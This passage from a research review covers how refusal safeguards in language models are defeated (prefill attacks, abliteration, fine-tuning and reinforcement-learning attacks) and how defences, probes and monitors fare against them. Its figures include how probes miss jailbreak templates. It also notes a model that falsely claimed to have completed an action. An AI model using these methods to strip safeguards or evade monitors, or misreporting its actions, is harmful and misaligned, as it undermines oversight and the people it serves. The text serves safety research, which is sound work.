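| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | Close to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

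The first two scores measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use still rates low if it gives the user no new capability.

Because the rating depends on a comparison with existing tools, the same jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic, which published a similar draft in July, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been rated severe. Today it would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

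If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would also score at or near zero, although it led to a suspension of more than two weeks. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon only after the order. A rating that depends on comparing several models may come too late for the first decision. Whoever chooses the models can also influence the result. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

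### What reaches the classifier

On a hosted model, the request and the answer both pass through the provider's systems, whichever method the attacker used. Sharma and colleagues designed their output classifier with GCG and many-shot jailbreaking in mind, and it checks the answer the same way after either attack. An exchange classifier also checks any fabricated turns, including the invented offer in the Context Compliance Attack. If the attacker prefills the opening of an answer, that text becomes part of the answer, which the classifier can stop.

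A text classifier also stays in place when a user fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, but training can teach the model to evade it, as Halawi and colleagues and *Trojan-Speak* showed. Fine-tuning may also make a probe less reliable because it changes the activations the probe was trained on, so a provider would need to test the probe again on each tuned model.

These safeguards require the provider to run the model. If someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine, the provider sees neither the request nor the answer.

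## 2025 to 2026: defending models whose weights are public

Someone who downloads a model's weights can use all three methods, and can skip any safety classifier the developer publishes with the model. Any lasting protection therefore has to come from the weights or from what the model never learned.

The publisher of the detective-novel model could train it to keep refusing no matter how its answer begins, or try to make the refusals survive further training and editing. It could also leave Agatha Christie out of the training data.

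### Prefills on recent open models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 models from six providers. They wrote five versions of each opening for each of 179 harmful requests, which focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an answer as a success only if two judge models both rated it strongly helpful.

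The researchers looked most closely at six large, recent models. The most effective kind of prefill worked on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% with four of the others. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds succeeded on nearly every request with five of the models, and on 75% with the sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Trying all 23 kinds takes 115 attempts per request, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 complied at least once with 83% of the requests in that test, so prefills could add little. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently until the researchers added a prefill. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

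The wording of the opening strongly affected the success rate. A general promise to help worked on 19.6% of requests on average, and a promise that named the subject worked on 47.1%. The most effective kind, which imitated a system message, reached 73.7%. Differences in wording may explain why two other papers report different results for Llama-3.1-8B. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis reached 77.1% with an opening that restated the request. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, reached only 10% on requests from the same collection with a fixed opening that named no subject, but they also used a different judge.

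Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested two other small models, and all three refused more than 93% of plain requests. With a prefill, the highest success rate on Gemma-7B was 23.1%, while Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request. Qwen had been the least likely of the three to comply with plain requests, so a high refusal rate is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a prefill. Gemma often continued the false opening briefly, then contradicted it by refusing. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that developers train models to backtrack in this way.

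### Reasoning models

Some models that reason before they answer resist prefills better, but not fully. When Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning, as they usually did, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several others often wrote out the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Someone running their own copy can read the reasoning, so the refusal doesn't keep the harmful content from them.

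OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more robust. Even with all the openings available, prefilling its reasoning worked on only 25% of requests. Leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the final answer instead raised success to at least 99%, but skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. It scored 96.2% on a set of maths problems without a prefill, and most kinds of opening lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening that imitated the model's own safety check worked on 92.2% of requests and lowered the maths score by only 4.8 points.

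An opening written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with about 32% for the best general kind. Cutting the model's reasoning short after this opening raised the rate to 83.8%. Struppek and colleagues did little to refine these openings, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

Prefills can also match abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusal. Abliterated versions of gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3-Next models complied with 78% to 98% of the requests. When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of answers for clarity and detail, it chose the prefilled answer 86.9% of the time for gpt-oss but usually chose the abliterated model's answer for Qwen. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and most of the requests were for general information rather than help with a specific technical problem.

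### Training a model to ignore a prefill

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to an altered input as it would to the original. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied it to prefills. For a harmful request $x$ and a false opening $\hat{y}$ of $k$ tokens, their most successful version minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

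The first distribution is the original model's prediction for the first token of its answer, with nothing prefilled. The second is the trained model's prediction partway through the false opening. The training pulls the second towards the first at every position. After "The murderer", for example, the detective-novel model should still give a high probability to the first word of an apology. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues tried has a similar aim, but it trains the model on written refusals. Here the target is the original model's own prediction, although Gautam and colleagues also included a small amount of training on written refusals to keep the model from drifting towards compliance.

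They tested the result on 50 harmful requests from a different dataset. Before training, a prefill raised the compliance rate by 52 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 36 on Gemma-3-27B. After training, the prefill made no difference on either model, and Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than a point. With only 50 requests, the test could easily have missed an increase of a few points. These figures also cover only the increase caused by the prefill, so the models may still have complied with some requests.

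Three other versions trained the model to match its internal states instead of its predictions, and none worked on its own. A token's internal state depends only on the tokens before it, and a prefill comes after the request. The states over the request are therefore the same with or without the prefill, so there is nothing for the training to correct. One of these versions made Gemma considerably worse, and prefills then raised its compliance by 80 points.

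Struppek and colleagues got past Qwen3-Next Thinking with openings tailored to that model. Gautam and colleagues did not report testing their trained model this way. Someone with the weights could also try to fine-tune the new behaviour away. The method may be more useful to a company that hosts an open model and wants to keep offering prefills, since its customers cannot change the weights.

### Refusals meant to survive fine-tuning

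Other defences try to make the weights themselves hard to misuse. One of the best known, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during the developer's own training. At each step, the developer fine-tunes the current model on harmful data, measures how strongly the result prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attack achieves less:

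$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

Here $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$. The first term is large when the attacked model favors harmful answers, the second is large when the model gets worse at ordinary tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

SEAM, another defence, is meant to make an attack ruin the model. Earlier work by He and colleagues had shown that a training step on one example also helps with another when their gradients point the same way. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else, leaving the attacker with a compliant model that is of little use.

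Both defences are designed to stop attackers who fine-tune the model. Abliteration takes no training steps, so it doesn't trigger SEAM's trap and isn't one of the attacks TAR simulates. Kuo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also tried their own defence, ART (abliteration-resistant tuning). ART abliterates the model at each training step, then adjusts the original weights to make harmful answers less likely after abliteration.

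| Defence | Success of fine-tuning attack | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

The combination of TAR and ART did best overall, but abliteration still worked on two-thirds of the requests. The result for TAR alone seems unstable, because abliteration succeeded against it only 26% of the time in another experiment in the same paper, with the same model and benchmark.

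In that experiment, the researchers made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version complied. This favours the attacker, though perhaps not by much. When they used separate requests to choose ten versions in advance, those ten achieved on average about 85% of the full set's success rate. For SEAM, a single version chosen this way still complied with 58% of the benchmark requests.

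TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%. ART made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, when the original had refused none.

### Stronger tests of the same defences

Even against fine-tuning, these defences are weaker than their developers' tests suggested. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had trained to be more robust. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful version of the model whose score on a general test had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can seem successful when the model complies but knows very little. Qwen3-8B's score, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% under one unrestricted attack.

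All 21 models ended up scoring above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply with a particular jailbreak, was the most damaging attack on 14 of them. The published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack it scored 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers that didn't follow the required format.

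Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. There, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. Against a full-strength attack, every version they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

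The weaker attack is closer to what a customer can do through a fine-tuning service that screens data and limits training. Such a service might still benefit from these defences, but someone with the weights can train on any data for as long as they like. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the same gap across the field. Papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

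### Whether abliteration is getting harder

Model developers may have made refusal harder to remove without using any of these special defences. Ordinary abliteration increasingly fails on the latest models, according to the creator of a newer editing method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA). ARA adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that the matrix's outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction.

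In November 2026, Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models. He edited each model with ARA and with three or four methods based on refusal directions. He allowed 100 trials per method and limited how far the edit could change the model's first word on harmless requests. A judge model then counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

The changes in the table are in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model kept more of its refusals. The last column gives the result of whichever method worked best on each model.

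| Older and newer model | Refusals before editing | Change, direction methods | Change, ARA | Fewest refusals after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
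| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

Abliteration has not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair fits the ARA author's claim best, because the direction methods left far more refusals on the newer model than on the older one, and ARA did not. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA did much worse on the newer model. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, and every newer model refused at most 18% of the harmful requests after at least one of the methods.

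Many of the differences are uncertain. Young ran each method only once on the larger models. When he repeated the searches on the smallest pair with a different random seed, ARA's 14-point difference disappeared. In the Gemma pair, the increase for the direction methods came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, and on the other requests the newer model was slightly easier to edit. Only the OLMo increase, among the table's differences for the four larger pairs, was clearly bigger than the variation between runs by both of his estimates of that variation.

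The limit of 100 trials also makes the newer models look safer than they are. An edited version of Qwen3.8-27B that other people had already published refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version, and a similarly published version of Olmo-3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. These versions' average scores on tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals'. An answer that isn't a refusal is not always harmful, however. In the four larger pairs, a second judge classified about three-quarters of such answers as harmful.

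Developers can also train a model specifically to resist abliteration. Young cites a method that simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training, which cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. But a model trained this way was among the 21 in *TamperBench*, and other attacks still broke it. Another defence he cites trains the model to give false answers to most of the hazardous requests it receives after an attacker removes its refusals. That could waste the attacker's time, especially if she cannot check the answers herself.

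### Leaving the knowledge out

Most of these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep people from reaching it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that the model doesn't learn it, and presents this as a way to build safeguards that resist tampering.

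This approach reduces what an attacker gains by removing a refusal. If the model's publisher had left everything about *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* out of the training data, a prefill of "The murderer is" would only produce a guess. Abliteration would stop the model from refusing, but the model still couldn't give the name. The ten-example fine-tuning attacks cost so little because the models already had the knowledge, and those examples would not supply it here.

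An attacker can still supply the text that filtering removed. If she pastes the last chapter into the prompt, or a search tool fetches it for her, a model that can read an ordinary novel can find the murderer in it. She could also fine-tune the model on the chapter to store the murderer's name in its weights. Filtering therefore protects best when the material is hard to find or the attacker wouldn't recognise it, and less well when she already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

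Teaching a model a whole field by fine-tuning should be harder than removing its refusals, because the attacker needs accurate text on the subject and enough training for the model to learn it. The size of that difference matters for this defence, but *TamperBench* does not measure it, because Hossain and colleagues studied only defences based on refusal.

Filtering also has practical limits. A developer has to choose what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, and cannot filter the data afterward for a model that already exists. Some subjects are also much easier to filter out than others. A filter might remove papers on one pathogen and leave most of biology intact, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. In January 2026, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis wrote that nobody had yet applied such filtering at scale.

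### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot prevent people from removing a model's refusals can still find out what the model could do without them. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve hacking challenges.

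This is a more demanding test than fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing, because it is also meant to add dangerous skills. The browser also matters because it lets the model look up what it doesn't know. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field.

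OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the capabilities of models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored as well as gpt-oss-120b or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, and they said the results contributed to the decision to release it.

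The comparison with other open models is reasonable for a single release, but if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed threshold such as High avoids this problem if the developer keeps to it. The tests also show only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025. Someone with better training methods or tools may later get more capability out of the same weights, and OpenAI cannot recall them.

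Open weights also have benefits. Kuo and colleagues mention that people can adapt a model to their needs, run it privately on their own machines, and study it openly. Much of the research on refusal directions, prefills and tampering depended on weights that anyone could download. The first two benefits come from the same control that makes misuse hard to prevent. No provider sees the conversations when people run a model themselves, so a hospital can keep its patients' records away from outside companies, but no provider can notice an attacker or close the attacker's account.

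The balance therefore depends largely on what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Struppek and colleagues note that open models still trail the best hosted ones, which limits the harm for now. Hossain and colleagues put the gap at only several months and add that leading companies have warned their own models may be approaching dangerous levels of capability. Even if an open model would have passed OpenAI's test in 2025, its successor could fail. The developer could still offer that successor as a hosted service, where classifiers and account bans remain possible.

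## 2026: what each route changes inside the model

A fine-tuned model, an abliterated model and an unaltered model with a prefill can all answer the same harmful request, and all three answers count equally toward an attack success rate. The models may still differ in what else they can do, whether they would call the request harmful if asked, and how easily someone could restore their refusals. Those differences matter to anyone who wants to repair a model or detect an attack from the model's activations.

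### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked that the harmfulness and refusal directions they had found represented different things. They gave models harmless requests and asked them to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not.

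Adding the harmfulness direction moved Qwen2-7B's answer towards "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is both the correct answer and a typical way to refuse. The detective-novel model could likewise represent a question as a request for a spoiler and still name the murderer.

The template tokens between the instruction and the answer seem to matter for refusal. Leaving them out lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

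### Reinforcement learning against refusal

Supervised fine-tuning needs harmful answers for the model to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only requests and a judge. The model writes several answers to a request, the judge scores fuller compliance higher, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the same technique with the opposite scoring to make models safer.

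A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose the detective-novel model answers a question four times. Three answers are refusals and score 0, and one names the murderer and scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the answer with the name gets about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. If all four answers scored the same, the model would learn nothing. The method therefore works only if some answers are at least slightly more compliant than others.

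In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They scored each model by multiplying its attack success rate by the share of its ordinary performance that it kept. Their method scored 81% on average, or 79% when they trained on a single request. Published abliterated versions of the models averaged 69%. TwinBreak, which removes parameters associated with safety, averaged 58% on the models it could handle.

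The single request concerned misinformation and was milder than much of the test material. It still raised gpt-oss-20b's success rate from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, a set of requests in 44 categories. Abliteration reached only 70% there but did slightly better than the single-request method on three of the other four sets.

Such broad effects make sense if refusal is largely one shared response to many kinds of request, and the model can already answer them. Training an image generator on sexual content had a weaker and less consistent effect on violent and disturbing images, perhaps because the generator had never learned to produce some of them. Microsoft (2026) advises teams that adapt a model to test its safety as well as its abilities, since small amounts of training data can change its safety without harming its abilities.

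### Three altered models compared

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and abliteration on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both kinds of training used 64 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to other harmful requests from 1 to 5, and all the altered models scored close to 5.

Their other abilities differed much more. Each cell below gives the result for Qwen, then Llama.

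| Version | School maths solved | Instructions followed | Nonexistent things accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8%, 76.9% | 68.9%, 60.3% | 60.8%, 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.6%, 2.4% | 24.9%, 23.6% | 96.8%, 98.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7%, 77.5% | 66.8%, 60.9% | 98.8%, 97.0% |
| Abliteration | 84.7%, 77.0% | 69.5%, 60.9% | 75.5%, 12.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning almost destroyed Llama's ability to do school maths, but the method itself may not be the cause. Kabir and Tiganj set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 100 times higher than for reinforcement learning. They also kept fine-tuning until the model was about as compliant as the one trained with reinforcement learning, and more training did more damage. Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuning had not lowered a larger Llama model's scores on two general tests. Kabir and Tiganj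 also report no repeat runs with different random seeds.

Reinforcement learning preserved maths and instruction-following ability, but it led the models to describe nonexistent things as if they were real. In one example, a model claimed to have completed an action it had no means of performing. Using a judge that rewards compliance may train a model to accept requests even when it can't fulfil them. Another 50 training steps that rewarded the models for admitting their limits cut false acceptance to 78.8% on Qwen and 2.0% on Llama. Both models still complied with most harmful requests.

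The altered Llama models also differed more in harmfulness than the first scores suggest. On a different set of requests, Kabir and Tiganj counted answers that complied and passed a check on their content. The fine-tuned Llama produced such answers 30.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% after abliteration and 66.4% after reinforcement learning. The three Qwen models were much closer, at 54% to 56%. A score near 5 from a judge model evidently does not guarantee a useful answer.

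### Asking the model to reconsider

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models whether a harmful request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether a helpful answer would contain usable harmful guidance. Models trained with reinforcement learning judged the requests much as the originals did, while the judgements of models trained with supervised fine-tuning collapsed. Abliteration weakened Qwen's judgements somewhat and left Llama's nearly intact.

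A further test added an instruction for each model to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe. The table gives the harmfulness scores without and with this instruction. The lowest possible score is 1.

| Model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.00, then 1.00 | 4.8, then 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.00, then 2.70 | 4.9, then 2.5 |

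Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works after reinforcement learning because the model still recognises harm, while fine-tuned models no longer do and barely respond to reflection. The Qwen scores fit this explanation, but the Llama scores don't. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points for the Llama trained with reinforcement learning, and ended lower. Only one pair of Qwen models therefore supports the claimed contrast.

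The fine-tuned Llama could still follow only a few instructions, so it might have scored lower because it failed to follow the longer prompt. In that case the conclusion about lost recognition could still be right, but a harmfulness score alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from nonsense.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning need not erase a model's recognition of harm. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 400 harmful examples, it began to accept harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the instruction still represented them as harmful almost as strongly as before. Zhao and colleagues measured activations, whereas Kabir and Tiganj asked their model for a judgement. The two results are compatible if Kabir and Tiganj's heavier training damaged the model's ability to answer questions about harm more than it damaged the underlying representation.

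Reinforcement learning can change a model's judgement of harm as well as its behaviour. Russinovich and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B rate 100 harmful requests from 0 to 9 before and after their single-request training. The average fell from 7.97 to 5.96, still on the harmful side of the scale, and 93 of the requests received a lower rating. The two teams used different models, questions and training settings, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

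### Putting the refusal direction back

If an attack has only weakened the refusal direction, restoring it should make the model refuse again. Kabir and Tiganj ran the original and altered models on the same request and measured how far each one's activations lay along the original refusal direction $v$. They then corrected the altered model's activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lambda(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{altered}})\,v$$

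The two values of $\alpha$ are the measured amounts, and setting $\lambda = 1$ restores the original amount exactly. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, as in the earlier abliteration example, and suppose the original model has $\alpha = 3$. An altered activation of $(4, -3)$ has $\alpha = 0$. Adding $3v$ gives $(5.8, -0.6)$, which has a component of 3 along $v$. The part at right angles to $v$ doesn't change.

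The correction restored refusal strongly after abliteration, partly after reinforcement learning and hardly at all after supervised fine-tuning. The first result is expected, since the correction puts back what abliteration removed. The weaker results after the other two methods suggest that training changed something beyond this direction. The correction can help diagnose the damage, but it is not a practical repair. It requires running the original model on every request, and anyone who can do that could use the original model's answers.

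Russinovich and colleagues also found a partial change in Gemma 2 9B. They described refusal with four directions instead of one and found that reinforcement learning had rotated this set by an average of about 29 degrees. Removing the original set from the original model cut its refusal rate on 42 harmful requests from 100% to 28.6%. Removing the rotated set from the same model cut the rate only to 61.9%, so the two sets overlap only partly.

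### Prompts that hide the harm and prompts that suppress refusal

Jailbreak prompts change a model's activations but not its weights, and the changes differ by type of jailbreak. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B after it had read successful jailbreaks and before it began to answer.

DAN, the role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. With PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, the refusal signal was active but the model no longer represented the request as harmful. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

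The PAIR result counts against Chua and colleagues' broader claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. If a model can comply while that direction is active, the direction can't explain the whole decision. The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, DAN and PAIR prompts both produced moderate to high signals for harm and refusal, while CodeAttack prompts again produced signals similar to those of a harmless prompt.

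Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on other models. Persuasive prompts sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless. GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates tended to suppress refusal, often while the model still represented the request as harmful.

In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the harm signal returned once the model began to write the harmful answer. It was strong under DAN and PAIR and weaker under CodeAttack. The researchers measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so a monitor that checks other tokens might detect a weaker signal.

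HARC, a proposed defence, trains a model to activate the harm and refusal directions together. On Llama, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. This fits the idea that the training can strengthen a harm signal only where one exists. However, ordinary refusal training on the same data cut PAIR's rate to 4.7%, so linking the two directions may not be what stopped that attack. HARC had a clearer advantage on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model wrongly refused 3.5% of them, compared with 23.9% after the ordinary training. But fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples broke HARC's protection.

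### Reading the prompt before its last token

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt can miss a request that appears earlier. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then put harmful requests inside jailbreak templates.

| Share flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
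| The same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless requests | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The harmless requests in the last row come from XSTest, a test set of questions that sound dangerous.

Doda could locate the original request in some of the jailbreak prompts that the probe had missed. When he applied the probe at the request instead of at the end of the prompt, it flagged every one of these. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probe also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt. A monitor that reacted to any high score would therefore catch all the jailbreaks but also block all the harmless questions.

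Looking at the order of the activations worked better. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences of activations from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then compared how well each explained a new prompt of $T$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right]$$

Here $z_{1:T}$ is the sequence of activations. The method flags a prompt as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold set on plain prompts. It detected 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed and flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Doda presents it as a diagnostic and did not test attacks designed to evade it.

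### Where a prefill takes hold

A prefill comes after the request, so it cannot change what the model has already computed about the request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that prefilling the reply with "Sure, here is" cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the end of the prompt necessarily gave the same reading with and without the prefill.

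Under the prefill, the model complied even with requests that it represented as harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the requests it answered averaged 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

The harm reading may still have some influence when the prefill commits less firmly to complying. With such a prefill, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm reading about 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. That is above the 50% expected by chance, but 70 requests are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

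Kwon tested where the prefill has its effect by adding the harm direction to the model's activations over different parts of the answer. The full span covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole span | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the answer only | 9% |

The first half, which included the prefill and about seven generated tokens, was enough for the whole effect. Adding the direction only to generated tokens, without the prefill, restored refusal at most 3% of the time. This agrees with the shallow-alignment account that the start of an answer matters most, but the effect needs more than the start alone.

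Adding any large vector to a model can disrupt its output. In a related test over the whole span, the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of requests and random directions restored it on 14%, so disruption probably caused part of the recovery. A stronger intervention added the difference between the model's average internal state when refusing and when complying. In the first half of the answer, this restored refusal on 74% of new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored it on none.

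### Safety failure or ordinary continuation

A prefill might switch off a safety mechanism, or it might work as any opening does, by making a matching continuation more likely. Kwon tested these explanations by stopping the early generated tokens from attending directly to the prefill. Attention is the part of the model that draws information from earlier tokens.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of its answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. In a control that blocked a similar amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusals were at 1%. Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base model, which had no safety training for a prefill to disable. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

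The base models depended on the prefill much as the chat model did, so most of its effect appears to be ordinary next-token prediction. This favours the self-consistency explanation of why false history works. Safety training does seem to affect what happens when the prefill loses its influence. The chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon's test can't distinguish a suppressed safety mechanism from a learned habit of refusing.

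These are one author's experiments, mostly on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The basic prefill effect also appeared in models with 7 and 14 billion, but blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals in the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The probe's score averaged 0.97 on harmful requests from AdvBench, the set used to train it, but only 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest. Adding a second source of training data made the probe more sensitive, but raised its false alarm rate on harmless XSTest questions from 12% to 64%.

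### Reading harm partway through an answer

A monitor can also check the model's activations again after the answer has started. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) inserted the template's assistant marker into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. A simple probe on these activations distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy in validation tests on several model families. Probes at the last ordinary token of the answer performed consistently worse.

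With this probe, their defence stopped nearly all harmful continuations, even after prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. After a long prefill, the probe can use evidence from the harmful answer as well as the request. Inserting the marker can also prompt a refusal without the probe. When the researchers inserted it and let Claude Sonnet 4 continue, the model refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill, but more than 95% of the time after a 500-token one.

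Zhang and colleagues report that the defence also kept working after fine-tuning, including on harmful data. This is further evidence that a model can stop refusing requests while its activations still distinguish harmful text.

The table brings these results together. For the weights route, a monitor is useful only while a provider still runs the altered model.

| Attack | What changes | What survives | What a monitor could still read |
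|---|---|---|---|
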